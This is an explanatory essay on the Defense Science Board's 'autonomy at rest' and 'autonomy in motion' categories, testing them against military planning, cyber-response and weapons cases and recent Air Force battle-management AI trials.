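# Autonomy at Rest and Autonomy in Motion: Does Military Command AI Escape the Scrutiny Given to Weapons?

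## What did the Defense Science Board mean by autonomy at rest and in motion?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in machines that act in the physical world, such as drones and robotic vehicles, and in software that never leaves a computer, such as programs that sort intelligence, suggest targets or draft plans. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) calls the first "autonomy in motion" and the second "autonomy at rest". The board advises the US Secretary of Defense. Software at rest fires nothing itself, but it can help decide whom a force attacks and when, so it matters whether governments, engineers and the public examine it as closely as they examine autonomous weapons. The two categories are a natural place to start, but they are a poorer guide to power and risk than their names suggest.

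The Defense Science Board is a federal advisory committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice on science and technology. Zenko, in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, dates its work to the late 1950s. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the board to merge with the Defense Innovation Board into a new Science and Technology Innovation Board, according to the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon is now named.

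The autonomy study began in November 2014, when the Pentagon's head of acquisition, Frank Kendall, told the board to find the scientific, engineering and policy problems preventing wider use of autonomy in war. Ruth David, a consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force general, led it. The study's members came from Amazon, Google, IBM, Lockheed, several universities and the military's own laboratories. They finished gathering evidence in August 2015, dated the report June 2016 and released it in August 2016. Most of the report is advice on adopting autonomy faster, including fifteen proposed projects.

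The Defense Science Board only advises, and its report opens with a notice that its contents are not necessarily the Pentagon's official position, so its terms bind nobody. Kendall had asked how to get more autonomy into use, and the board used the headings to show the Pentagon where autonomy could be useful, not to sort systems by danger or by how much checking they need.

### A decision handed over, within limits

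The Defense Science Board defined autonomy as the result of "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which may then act "within specific boundaries". The board explained that this entity is a software algorithm, so software makes the decisions in a robot as well as in a planning program. People set the boundaries, and the board wanted only people to have the right to change a mission's parameters or its rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may use its weapons. The board also acknowledged that no machine or person is strictly autonomous, so it sometimes wrote of autonomous "capabilities" instead of autonomous systems.

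The board then distinguished autonomous systems from automated ones. An automated system follows prescriptive rules and can never deviate from them. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" in pursuit of a goal, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. In military usage, a course of action is a candidate plan put before a commander. By this test, a program that looks up fuel loads in a fixed table is automated, while one that drafts several routes to a target area, compares them and picks one would be autonomous.

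This is a demanding test, and people in and around the Pentagon did not apply it consistently. The board itself had used a looser definition in a 2012 study of drones and other unmanned systems. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, autonomy in that study meant automating a particular function within programmed limits, which is close to what the 2016 report rules out. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, used the term even more loosely in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech he gave in Brussels in spring 2016. His example was cruise control, because the driver has delegated to the car the authority to keep a certain speed. The board would presumably have called cruise control automated, because it does not compose courses of action.

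### Sorting by place

The Defense Science Board defined the two categories "in broad terms". Systems with autonomy at rest "operate virtually, in software, and include planning and expert advisory systems". An expert advisory system gives recommendations to a specialist. One of the report's commercial examples, IBM's Watson for Oncology, had taken in more than 12 million pages of medical text and recommended treatments to cancer doctors within 30 seconds. Systems with autonomy in motion, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, "have a presence in the physical world".

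The board used Amazon as an example of both kinds. Bookshops had an early advantage because they knew their regular customers' tastes, so Amazon built a recommendation engine that collected and assessed large amounts of data about its customers. The board classed this as autonomy at rest. Its example of autonomy in motion was a fully autonomous line that packed books for shipment. When the warehouses became a bottleneck, Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of mobile warehouse robots, in 2012. The packing line stays in place, so "motion" in the board's sense means acting on physical things, whether or not the machine travels.

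The recommendation engine fits the board's definition of autonomy rather badly. It ranks existing goods, which only loosely counts as composing a course of action. In a table of what autonomous systems could do in 2016, the board listed rule-based decisions on specific tasks and learning from training data as "available today". It listed generating and pruning options, which is roughly what its definition requires, as "likely available near term". Much of what the board called autonomy at rest in 2016 therefore probably did not meet its strict definition.

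That table follows a second scheme, which divides the underlying technology into four groups:

- **Sense** covers sensors and the software that makes one picture out of their data.
- **Think/Decide** covers analysis, reasoning and learning, and AI supplies most of it.
- **Act** covers movement and the handling of objects.
- **Team** covers cooperation between people and machines, and among machines.

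Every autonomous system needs some mixture of these. The board noted that robots typically add extra sensors, actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement) and mobility to an intelligent system. Without the physical Act technologies, the system is an example of autonomy at rest.

Greg Zacharias, the Air Force's chief scientist and a member of the study, had given almost exactly that account months before the report came out. In November 2015 a House subcommittee asked him what autonomy at rest was, and his answer is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* (2016). Zacharias said a drone or a self-driving car has three parts: sensors or databases that describe its surroundings, onboard "smarts" that work out what to do, and a subsystem that moves it. If the smarts are moved to a command or planning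 centre on the ground, the system still takes in data and reasons, but its output is a display or a spoken answer, as with Apple's Siri. Zacharias told the members that this converts autonomy in motion into autonomy at rest. He also said engineers could reuse one reasoning module in several places and might save on testing it.

If relocating the same reasoning software is enough to change its category, then the category depends on where the software runs, not on how much it may decide. Cases from 2016 cover every combination of the two. Watson is at rest and only advises. Alongside its news of the board's report, the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET reported that Terry Halvorsen, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, wanted security tools that would also be at rest but have full authority to act. They would detect an attack on his network and quarantine part of it at once, with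 no person involved, because people are too slow. Among moving machines, the lane-departure warning that Work described to his Brussels audience only alerts the driver, while a self-driving car steers.

The phrase "at rest" is slightly misleading. It suggests software that waits passively for a question, and the board's examples of planning and advisory systems encourage that reading, but the board's definition does not. Even when a person makes the final choice, somebody has let the software decide which options to show and in what order.

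### Where the two terms came from

The board did not coin the terms in its report. At the hearing, Zacharias credited Craig Fields, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, as the person he first heard them from. Fields also chaired the Defense Science Board and signed the letter forwarding the finished study. He is therefore the earliest known source, though Zacharias did not say whether Fields invented the terms or picked them up elsewhere.

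The study's terms of reference contained the idea, though not the words. The board was to consider decision aids, planning systems, logistics and surveillance as well as war-fighting, according to Zacharias's summary in *Autonomous Horizons*, a set of 2016 slides. The words appeared in an Air Force document before the board published them. In his written statement for the hearing, *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* (2015), Zacharias observed that much of the Pentagon's effort went into autonomy in motion, meaning robotics and unmanned vehicles. He added that the Air Force's research laboratory also worked on autonomy at rest for intelligence and surveillance. One of its products extracted map coordinates from analysts' chat messages.

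In the same statement, Zacharias also used the terms to sort projects by level of command. He marked planning aids for a whole mission "at rest", and both cooperation within a group of aircraft and the systems of a single aircraft "in motion". His example of a single-aircraft system was a device that keeps F-16s from flying into the ground, which was by then credited with saving two pilots. In this usage, autonomy at rest belongs to the highest level, where people decide what the mission will be. The board's definition does not tie autonomy at rest to any level of command, but Zacharias's usage may indicate where the military puts such software.

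The Pentagon's leaders took up the study's findings but not its vocabulary. In November 2015, Work named the board's study as one of two efforts behind a new strategy for keeping a military edge over Russia and China, according to the transcript of the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*. A month later, he set out five technological building blocks for the strategy in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). Two of them come close to the board's pair. "Human-machine collaboration" meant machines that help people make better decisions, and "human-machine combat teaming" meant people operating with unmanned systems. Work sorted them by what the machine does for the person, and he did not mention rest or motion in that speech. Neither Zenko nor C4ISRNET mentioned the pair when they covered the report's release, although both quoted its definition of an autonomous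 system.

The terms did get some later use. In September 2017, a U.S. Navy research advisory committee opened its summary by claiming that autonomy, "both mobile and 'at rest,'" would change warfare as thoroughly as steel or gunpowder had. The committee replaced "in motion" with "mobile" and kept "at rest", but put it in quotation marks, as writers do with a phrase that readers may not know.

The phrases resemble "data at rest", the standard computer security term for stored data, as opposed to data moving across a network. Fields or someone before him may well have had that term in mind, but when Zacharias explained the phrases to Congress, he started from the parts of a robot and did not mention stored data.

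### Command, targeting and the person in the loop

Much of the software at issue serves command and control, which means directing forces. Work explained the term in Brussels using the example of British air defences in the Second World War. Radar and lookouts formed a sensor grid, which reported what was happening. Fighters, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons formed an effects grid, which responded. Command and control was the grid between them, made up of underground command posts linked by telephone, where people took in the reports, decided where to mass the fighters and passed on the orders. Command-level AI is software that proposes or makes choices in that middle grid about targets, plans or the use of forces. When it offers an assessment or a recommendation and a person decides, it is usually called a decision-support system.

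The choices that matter most here are part of the targeting cycle, the process that runs from setting objectives to assessing the results of a strike. In 2016, the Defense Science Board described this cycle for air operations. Commanders set objectives, planners chose targets in general terms, and intelligence staff then identified specific targets. The commander weighed the risks against the likely value and settled the plan. Staffs then coordinated the air, land and sea forces before the mission took place and the damage was assessed. The sequence often took several days. Software at rest can contribute to every step except the physical strike.

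People can oversee such a system in two ways. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for the person to confirm or refuse it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself within its design limits while the person supervises. This supervisor is usually pictured as having a veto, but in the board's diagram the supervisor can also let the system exceed those limits to take advantage of an opportunity. Both arrangements are possible for software and for machines.

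Scrutiny can mean binding rules, such as treaties, laws and Pentagon directives. It can also mean testing and review, the technical trials and legal checks a system goes through before and after a force starts to use it. Or it can mean public and political attention from journalists, campaigners, legislators and diplomats. A system may get a lot of one kind and little of another. For instance, the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons is a binding rule, but as C4ISRNET reported from the board's study, it bans no autonomous weapon outright and requires a much more rigorous review before anyone develops one.

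The distinction between autonomy at rest and autonomy in motion ought to matter least in testing. Zacharias gave Congress four reasons why autonomous systems are hard to test, and all four can apply to a planning program in a headquarters. Complex software can behave in ways nobody anticipated. The combinations of inputs, outputs and conditions are too numerous to specify. Trials need real people working with the system, which takes time and limits how much testers can cover. A system that learns will change after it has passed, so it may need testing again.

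## Where does the line fall in hard cases?

The Defense Science Board's 2016 report proposed fifteen projects but did not classify them as autonomy at rest or autonomy in motion. Ten were demonstrations that the board thought the Pentagon could start immediately. The other five were "stretch problems", harder research goals that teams would mostly pursue through repeated competitions. The fifteen projects are a fair test of the two categories because the board chose them itself. In the table below, a project is at rest if it would produce only software, and in motion if its main purpose is to make machines move or handle things with less human control. It is mixed if its software depends so closely on particular machines that either label would leave out something important.

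| No. | Project | Estimated cost | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Cyber-attack warnings | $50 million over 3 years | At rest | Software agents search secret and public data and produce warnings |
| 13 | Onboard sensing | $80 million over 3 years | Mixed | Analysis software runs aboard a drone and can redirect its sensors |
| 14 | Intelligence from seized media | $20–30 million over 2–3 years | At rest | Software searches captured phones and computers and reports to analysts |
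| 15 | Radio spectrum management | $400 million over 5 years, plus $180 million over 3 years | Mixed | Software shares out frequencies among transmitters and jammers in the field |
| 16 | Sea-mine clearance | $60 million a year for 3 years | In motion | Underwater vehicles find and destroy mines |
| 17 | Automated cyber-response | $50 million a year for 2–3 years | At rest | Software picks and launches countermeasures across networks |
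| 18 | Offensive sea mining | $60 million over 3 years | In motion | A large underwater vehicle releases smaller armed ones |
| 19 | Drones for ground troops | $40 million over 3 years | In motion | A squadron of aircraft divides up soldiers' requests |
| 20 | Predictive logistics | $10 million over 2 years | At rest | Software forecasts needs and adjusts supply plans |
| 21 | Relocatable robotic warehouse | $30 million over 3 years | Mixed | Planning software works with robots that move the stock |
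| 22 | Early warning of social movements | $75 million over 4 years | At rest | Software forecasts events and compares possible responses |
| 23 | Swarms | $25 million a year | In motion | Hundreds or thousands of simple machines act together |
| 24 | Intrusion detection on the Internet of Things | $80 million over 5 years | At rest | Software looks for signs of attack in network traffic |
| 25 | Cyber-resilient vehicles | $60 million over 6 years | Mixed | Software restores or shuts down computers inside a vehicle |
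| 26 | Air operations planning | $25 million a year | At rest | Software drafts plans for people to approve and carry out |

Seven projects count as at rest, four as in motion and four as mixed. The mixed projects cost the most, at $750 million, compared with $335 million to $395 million for those at rest and $280 million for those in motion. These totals exclude swarms and air planning, which have open-ended annual budgets. Spectrum management accounts for $580 million of the mixed total, so the most expensive project the board proposed is also one of the hardest to classify. Moving it to either of the other categories would make that category the most expensive.

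Onboard sensing is hard to classify because the software already existed on the ground. Airborne cameras were collecting far more video than radio links could carry, so the board wanted engineers to run the ground stations' tools for combining sensor data aboard a drone the size of a business jet. The drone would send down only what mattered to the mission, with a better than 90 percent chance of including the target information. This is the opposite of the move Zacharias described to Congress, in which a drone's reasoning goes to a headquarters. The software selects what analysts see in both places, but on the aircraft it could also redirect the sensors in flight, which the term "at rest" would not cover.

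The vehicle project has a similar problem. Its software would detect an attack on a vehicle's computers and work out which subsystems were corrupted and how much the mission needed them. It would then restore the essential ones from clean copies and isolate or shut down the others. This is all computing, but the board pointed out that people cannot operate some high-performance vehicles without automatic stabilisation, so shutting down the wrong subsystem could change how the vehicle moves. Spectrum management is also a computing task, negotiating which equipment may use which frequencies, but one of its aims is to maximise electronic attack on the enemy. The robotic warehouse is easier to divide. Planning software decides what stock should go where and robots carry it, so these could go under separate headings, like Amazon's recommendation engine and its packing line.

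The board's one relevant principle is that autonomy belongs to a whole system rather than a component. Whether a system is at rest or in motion therefore depends on where one draws its boundary, and the board did not explain how to choose. The warehouse's planning software is a system at rest when considered alone, but together with the robots it forms a system in motion.

### Software that blocks an attack by itself

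Automated cyber-response is the clearest case of software at rest that does more than advise. The board's argument for it was speed, as Halvorsen's was for his quarantine tools. It wanted US Cyber Command to build on Tutelage, a system from the intelligence agencies that already protected the Pentagon's main unclassified network. Tutelage inspected more than 3 million packets of data per second, and the board credited it with preventing hundreds of millions of attacks in five years. The new system would work as follows:

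1. Sensors watch for attacks in the military's own systems ("blue space"), in the attacker's systems ("red space") and in systems that the attacker is using without their owners' knowledge ("grey space").
2. An "option development engine" takes in the sensor data and drafts ways to stop the attack in time.
3. The engine compares the options with the limits set by law, policy, legal authority and the agreed rules of engagement, which people have already put into a form that software can read. It ranks the options that would stop the attack within those limits.
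4. If an option breaks no rule, the system carries it out and blocks the attack or stops its effect. Nobody approves the particular action.

If every option breaks at least one rule, the engine flags the conflict, then looks for a workaround or requests a waiver. Presumably a person grants the waiver, though the board did not say who. The board admitted that this process might be too slow to stop an imminent attack and might only prepare the network for the next one.

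The project fits the board's strict definition of autonomy better than most of the others. The software composes courses of action, selects one and acts on it within boundaries. People do their part beforehand by writing those boundaries, so much depends on how well they can turn legal limits into rules. Some limits should be easy to turn into rules, such as a list of networks the system must never touch. It is much less obvious how to write a rule for deciding whether the likely harm to a bystander's server is acceptable. The board went no further than telling Cyber Command to bring in legal and policy experts early to identify obstacles.

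"Blocking" also makes the project sound milder than it is. The response could target the attacker's infrastructure, its command and control or "the effectiveness of the operator", and the board wanted a clandestine global infrastructure to deliver it. Countermeasures in grey space could affect computers whose owners have done nothing wrong. At the start of its report, the board had imagined something bolder, an autonomous system that would manage a "rapid-fire exchange of cyber weapons and defenses" while finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Such a system would be close to a weapon but still count as autonomy at rest, and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, excludes cyber tools.

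To limit the risks, the board wanted Cyber Command to measure the system against records of past attacks on American targets, and to expand it gradually until it worked with "acceptable levels of unintended consequences". But it also wrote that protection missions, including this one, are largely defensive and so raise fewer policy issues than offensive lethal systems. It therefore judged a system's sensitivity by its purpose rather than by whether it was at rest or in motion.

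Blank's later notes on a class with Maynard Holliday, *Technology, Innovation and Modern War* (2020), repeat the board's definition of autonomy at rest and add missiles to autonomy in motion. Their example of autonomy at rest is cyber operations, "where you have to react at machine speed", so anyone who learned the distinction from these notes would not expect software at rest to wait for a person's approval.

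### A missile battery, a drone dispatcher and a planner

Many air and missile defence systems, including the American Patriot, have a manual and an automatic mode. In manual mode, as the Defense Science Board described it, the operator works with the system to identify and confirm targets, then launches an autonomous interceptor. In automatic mode, the system detects and engages targets while the operator watches and can call off an engagement.

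A battery that launches interceptors is in motion by the board's definition in both manual and automatic mode, even if the launcher stays parked. Yet switching modes changes whether a person decides on each shot, which is what most people would want to know about the battery. Classifying the fire-control computer separately as at rest would make the problem worse, because that label would apply both when the computer only gives advice in manual mode and when it decides to launch real missiles in automatic mode.

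The drone project for ground troops raises the same difficulty. The board imagined a squadron of 10 to 40 aircraft covering small units spread over a large area. A soldier would request surveillance, jamming or a strike by phone app or voice, giving an objective but no route. The aircraft would divide the jobs among themselves. They would need communications only "when lethal force is a factor", which suggests that the board expected a person to stay involved in strikes, though it did not say so.

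In the board's version, the dispatching software runs on the aircraft, so the project is plainly in motion. If the same software ran on a server at headquarters and radioed assignments to the drones, it would be at rest by Zacharias's account, even though the aircraft would fly to the same places on the same errands. The move would make some practical difference, since a central server is probably easier for staff to supervise or switch off. But the server stops being useful when an enemy jams the radio links, which is why the board wanted the aircraft to organise themselves.

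A purely advisory planner is a hard case for a different reason, because it may not be autonomous at all. Such a program drafts plans for a commander, who picks one and tells the staff to carry it out. The board's definition requires an autonomous system both to compose courses of action and to select among them, but here the commander does the selecting. Read strictly, the definition excludes the planner. Yet the board listed planners among its examples of autonomy at rest, so on this reading it was wrong to include them.

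A looser reading, which counts narrowing the options as selecting, avoids the contradiction. A planner that works through thousands of combinations of aircraft, routes and targets and shows the commander three has already selected. A program that listed every feasible plan in no particular order would compose without selecting, but it would be impractical for a commander to use. The looser reading also covers a great deal of ordinary software that sorts and ranks things, which is a drawback. It is still the better reading, as long as one specifies what the planner is autonomous about. The planner controls the shortlist but not the use of force, and the commander can reject all three plans and ask for more.

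### Four tests

These cases suggest four different tests for sorting autonomous systems, and they often disagree.

The simplest test is location, meaning where the computing happens. Zacharias's explanation implies this test, and it helps engineers, who need to know whether software must run on a small aircraft's limited power supply or keep working when the radio link fails. But it is a poor guide to how much the software can do, as the drone dispatcher shows. The Pentagon also had a reason to make location matter less over time. The Defense Science Board had advised it in a 2012 study to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle, according to a briefing by the Pentagon's Autonomy COI (2015), a "community of interest" that coordinated research in the field. One package could then, in principle, serve several vehicles and a headquarters.

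A second test is whether a system affects data or people and objects. This moves the headquarters dispatcher into the same group as the drones it commands, which seems right. But nearly all military software has physical effects eventually. The seized-media project would map an enemy's network of contacts from captured phones and computers, and the board expected this to inform further attacks during the same operation. When predictive logistics software decides to position supplies in advance, somebody then loads them onto a ship. The test therefore separates systems only if we ignore effects that depend on a later human decision.

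A third test is authority, meaning who may act. It is the closest to the board's own definition of autonomy. A cyber-response system has authority to act, while an advisory planner does not. The missile battery gains authority when the operator changes its mode, and a weapon can also gain it in mid-flight. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists "last mile targeting" among military uses of AI. In this use, a weapon that has limited autonomy, or has lost its link to its operator, finishes an attack with AI guidance. The test can mislead because authority on paper can differ from authority in practice. For example, a rule may reserve every decision for an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen.

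The remaining test counts the human steps between the software's output and its effect. Cyber-response has none, and neither does a battery in automatic mode, unless one counts a supervisor who could intervene but need not. A battery in manual mode has one. An air plan passes through several people, including the commander who approves it, the staff who turn it into orders and the crews who fly it. Counting steps can distinguish between two advisory systems that have the same authority but are very different distances from a strike. But an analyst who spends a day checking a target against other sources counts the same as one who spends a few seconds on it.

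Authority and the number of human steps are more useful than location for deciding how much scrutiny a system needs, and where the effect falls gives some idea of how serious a mistake could be. The board's 2012 framework was closer to this view. As Autonomy COI summarised it, the framework covered the scope of a system's control, how responsibility shifts between people and machines during a mission, and the trade-offs between the two. None of those depends on whether the system has wheels or wings. The 2016 headings are easier to remember, but they leave out most of that information.

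Wood and colleagues go further and argue that a system by itself rarely shows whether its use is permissible, and that the context and limits of its use usually matter far more. They group military AI by whether it supports decisions, controls weapons, supports operations or runs the bureaucracy, but they call this list loose because many systems combine several kinds of AI and the groups overlap. Their view seems right for the missile battery, where the operator can change the answer with a switch. It is less convincing for a program with no connection to anything that could carry out its recommendations, because its design rules out some uses.

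### The grid

Crossing the board's two headings with the authority test gives a small grid:

| | Advises | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | Air planner; analysis of seized phones and computers; forecasts of social movements | Automated cyber-response; supply software that awards contracts |
| In motion | Underwater vehicle that asks an operator to confirm a mine; missile battery in manual mode | Missile battery in automatic mode; field of armed underwater vehicles; swarm |

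According to the Defense Science Board, commercial supply software had by 2016 made basic functions, including contract award, "essentially autonomous" at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces. The software may only have followed fixed rules, in which case the board should have called it automated. Either way, software at rest can make commitments for an organisation, such as contracts, even though it fires no weapon.

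The mine-clearing vehicle shows why "in motion" and "acts" need separate places. It would search for mines by itself, pick out suspicious objects with sonar and optical sensors, and ask a distant operator to confirm what they were. People would keep control over destroying them. In the offensive sea-mining project, which used similar technology, a large underwater vehicle would travel to an enemy's shipping lanes and release smaller ones carrying explosives. These would recognise ships by their sounds and radio signals and attack the ones that matched a target. The board called the result a minefield of autonomous lethal vehicles. Both projects are in motion, but they differ from each other at least as much as either differs from a planning program.

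The grid works better for decisions than for whole systems. The mine-clearing vehicle acts when it steers and advises when it identifies a mine. An onboard sensing system acts when it chooses which video to send and advises when it marks something in that video as a target. Anyone who puts either system in a single cell has to decide which of its decisions matters most. For a military system that is usually the decision closest to the use of force, but in some operations the choice of which video analysts see could matter more.

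### Weapons and advisers in the targeting cycle

Most of the recent policy debate uses a different pair of categories, autonomous weapon systems and AI decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and place each in the targeting cycle. Autonomous weapons work only while a force carries out the mission. Decision-support systems can work throughout the cycle, although in mid-2025 Blanchard and Bruun thought that using these systems meaningfully to set goals was still more an aspiration than a reality.

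Blanchard and Bruun also distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by their role. An autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision that people have made in advance and in general terms, for instance by specifying a type of target. A decision-support system helps a person make a particular decision. This difference affects how mistakes cause harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, so the risk is direct. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person has to believe it and act on it before anyone gets hurt, so Blanchard and Bruun call the risk indirect.

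Decision-support systems influence the use of force indirectly, but that influence can still be large. People who activate an autonomous weapon have to foresee what it will do, and they may fail because the situation changes after they have made their legal judgements. With a decision-support system, users see the battlefield partly through the system itself. It filters and simplifies information on purpose, so it can mislead them without malfunctioning if its designers left something out. It also influences the decision much earlier, and may have helped to nominate the target, rank it above others and suggest the munition before a force launches a weapon.

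The SIPRI comparison fills a gap in the board's scheme by putting the relation between software and force at the centre. It also shows how little the two vocabularies overlap. Blanchard and Bruun note that some people classify landmines as autonomous weapons, but an ordinary landmine is not autonomous by the board's definition, because it does not compose or select anything. Unarmed warehouse robots are in motion but have no place in a comparison about targeting. The larger mismatch is automated cyber-response, in the grid's top right cell. It is not a decision-support system, because it does not wait for anyone to decide, and it is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because it attacks computers rather than people or physical objects. People can easily overlook it in a debate organised around weapons and decision-support systems.

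Blanchard and Bruun do not treat their own line as firm. Their example is Patriot, which crosses it with a change of mode, and they conclude that the label has to depend on the particular use. They suggest examining the conditions in which a system operates, what its hardware and software connect it to, and who may authorise what. In the worst case, they write, the operator passively approves recommendations and the decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice. Its role would still formally be advisory, with a human step before every strike.

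Connections to other equipment can also shorten the path from the software's output to the use of a weapon. Some experimental programmes link decision-support software to fire-control systems, so that it can cue a weapon automatically for its user. The same program might, on a computer with no link to a weapon, produce a list for an analyst to read later.

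## How much of today's command AI is autonomy at rest?

In 2016, the Defense Science Board called command and control "one of the most contentious applications of autonomy", but it expected real benefits, mainly speed. Staffs would need much less time to choose targets and assign missions, and commanders could redirect their forces sooner once fighting began. Under existing methods, each stage of planning produced a snapshot that could be out of date by the time the next stage used it. Software could keep updating the information and suggesting changes to the plan.

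The board wrote that commanders understood they could benefit from better and fresher information but also had significant concerns. It did not list these concerns, but its advice suggests what some of them were. It wanted planning software to justify its recommendations in terms commanders could follow, and it wanted staffs to understand when a predicted outcome depended heavily on particular data or methods. It also wrote that most autonomous combat systems should act under a field commander's direct oversight. It expected the first uses in combat to help staffs understand the situation and plan missions, so it expected command AI to start at rest.

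### Planning a day of air war

The board's fullest example was the Master Air Attack Plan, which matches a day's targets with the available aircraft and weapons. In a large operation, writing one could take 40 to 50 people 12 hours, and they had to finish 24 hours before the missions began. Other staff used that day to turn the plan into an Air Tasking Order, which tells each unit what to fly, and the units then worked out their own missions in detail. Some of the information behind a mission could therefore be 36 hours old at take-off. Planners had computer models, but each covered a single type of aircraft or effect, and the models weren't connected to each other.

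Software suits some steps of this process much better than others. The right-hand column below lists work that the board wanted to hand over to software or that later tools were built to do.

| Step | What people do | What software could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | Intelligence staff identify specific targets and rank them | Searching imagery for candidates and proposing a ranking |
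| Matching | Planners choose an aircraft and weapon for each target | Working out which matches are feasible and comparing them |
| Packaging | Planners add tankers, jammers and escorts, and set routes and times | Searching the combinations and finding conflicts |
| Approval | The commander weighs the risks against the likely value | Showing alternatives and their likely costs |
| Tasking order | Staff turn the plan into instructions for each unit | Most of the drafting and distribution |
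| Execution | Crews fly the missions and staff redirect them as events change | Comparing the plan with events and suggesting changes |
| Assessment | Analysts judge the damage | A first look at new imagery |

Matching and packaging are the most obvious jobs for software, because the combinations multiply quickly and each choice limits the others. If a tanker supports an early strike, a later strike may not have enough fuel. Approval is different because somebody still has to decide whether the target is worth the risk to an aircrew, even if a program can estimate that risk.

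American forces had already found a way around the slow plan. By the end of Operation Enduring Freedom, the campaign in Afghanistan, they could destroy a target less than 20 minutes after identifying it. In the Iraq war that followed, aircraft took off without planned targets and received targets in flight, inside a geographic area called a kill box. According to an analysis the board cited, almost 80 percent of the targets struck were in this class, outside the formal tasking process. The master plan still determined which aircraft went to which box.

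The board doubted that this would be enough against an opponent nearly as strong as the United States. The Americans would have to coordinate more kinds of aircraft, some of them unmanned, while both sides jammed each other's radios. The enemy could also exploit the delay by starting one operation as a decoy and switching to another once it was too late for the Americans to plan again.

It therefore asked the Air Force Research Laboratory to generate a new attack plan and tasking order within one hour of target development. This was more ambitious than cutting 12 hours to one, because the hour also had to include writing the order. At least two teams would compete, with time limits that might fall from 12 hours to six and then to one. The final test would take place at Red Flag, a large and realistic air combat exercise. After that, planning would continue during flight, with software comparing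 the plan with events in the background and helping the commander redirect aircraft.

The board's proposed one-hour limit begins only after target development, the step in which people establish what a target is. Checking whether a building is really a command post would therefore fall outside the limit. The board also warned that a better tool would not shorten planning unless workflow and staffing changed too.

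### What the Air Force's trials achieved

The Air Force has since tested parts of this work in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants were mostly battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, and they worked on much smaller problems than a full day's attack plan. Most of the published results come from Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing, or from officers who ran the experiments, so these accounts probably present the software favourably.

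*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment, held in Las Vegas in April 2025. Four companies and an Air Force team wrote software to work out which actions towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers first handled a scenario with their usual tools, then similar scenarios with the software. Their average decision time fell sevenfold. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did and made errors about as often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone used the software second.

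The second experiment covered the matching step, choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude was less positive in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People took about 16 minutes to write three plans and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, about 400 times as fast, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude concluded that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

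A person probably could not check them all. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem, and a reviewer keeping up with the software would have 0.6 seconds for each solution. Henley mentioned one tool whose recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, although a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid. The software would have to narrow the list before anyone saw it, so the person would check only the options it had kept.

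The third experiment, in September 2025, came closest to the packaging step. Six companies and an Air Force team built tools that drafted whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing, risk and supporting forces. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported that the tools took under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the human plans.

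These figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance, and the people were at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the participants under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, which the people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so its software could use them. A headquarters might not have time for that in a real crisis. The simulation could not fully model weather, so organisers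 added weather problems by hand.

Ohlund did not consider any of the tools ready for operational use. The Air Force lists generating courses of action as one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions", which she found useful as a starting point.

In May 2026, the Air Force joined several steps together in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool identified and categorised what appeared in incoming data, another matched it with available forces, and a third generated courses of action. Different companies had built the tools, and orchestrator software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. One captain said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the team could now finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour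 that one had previously taken. This was one user's impression, and the Air Force was still analysing its data.

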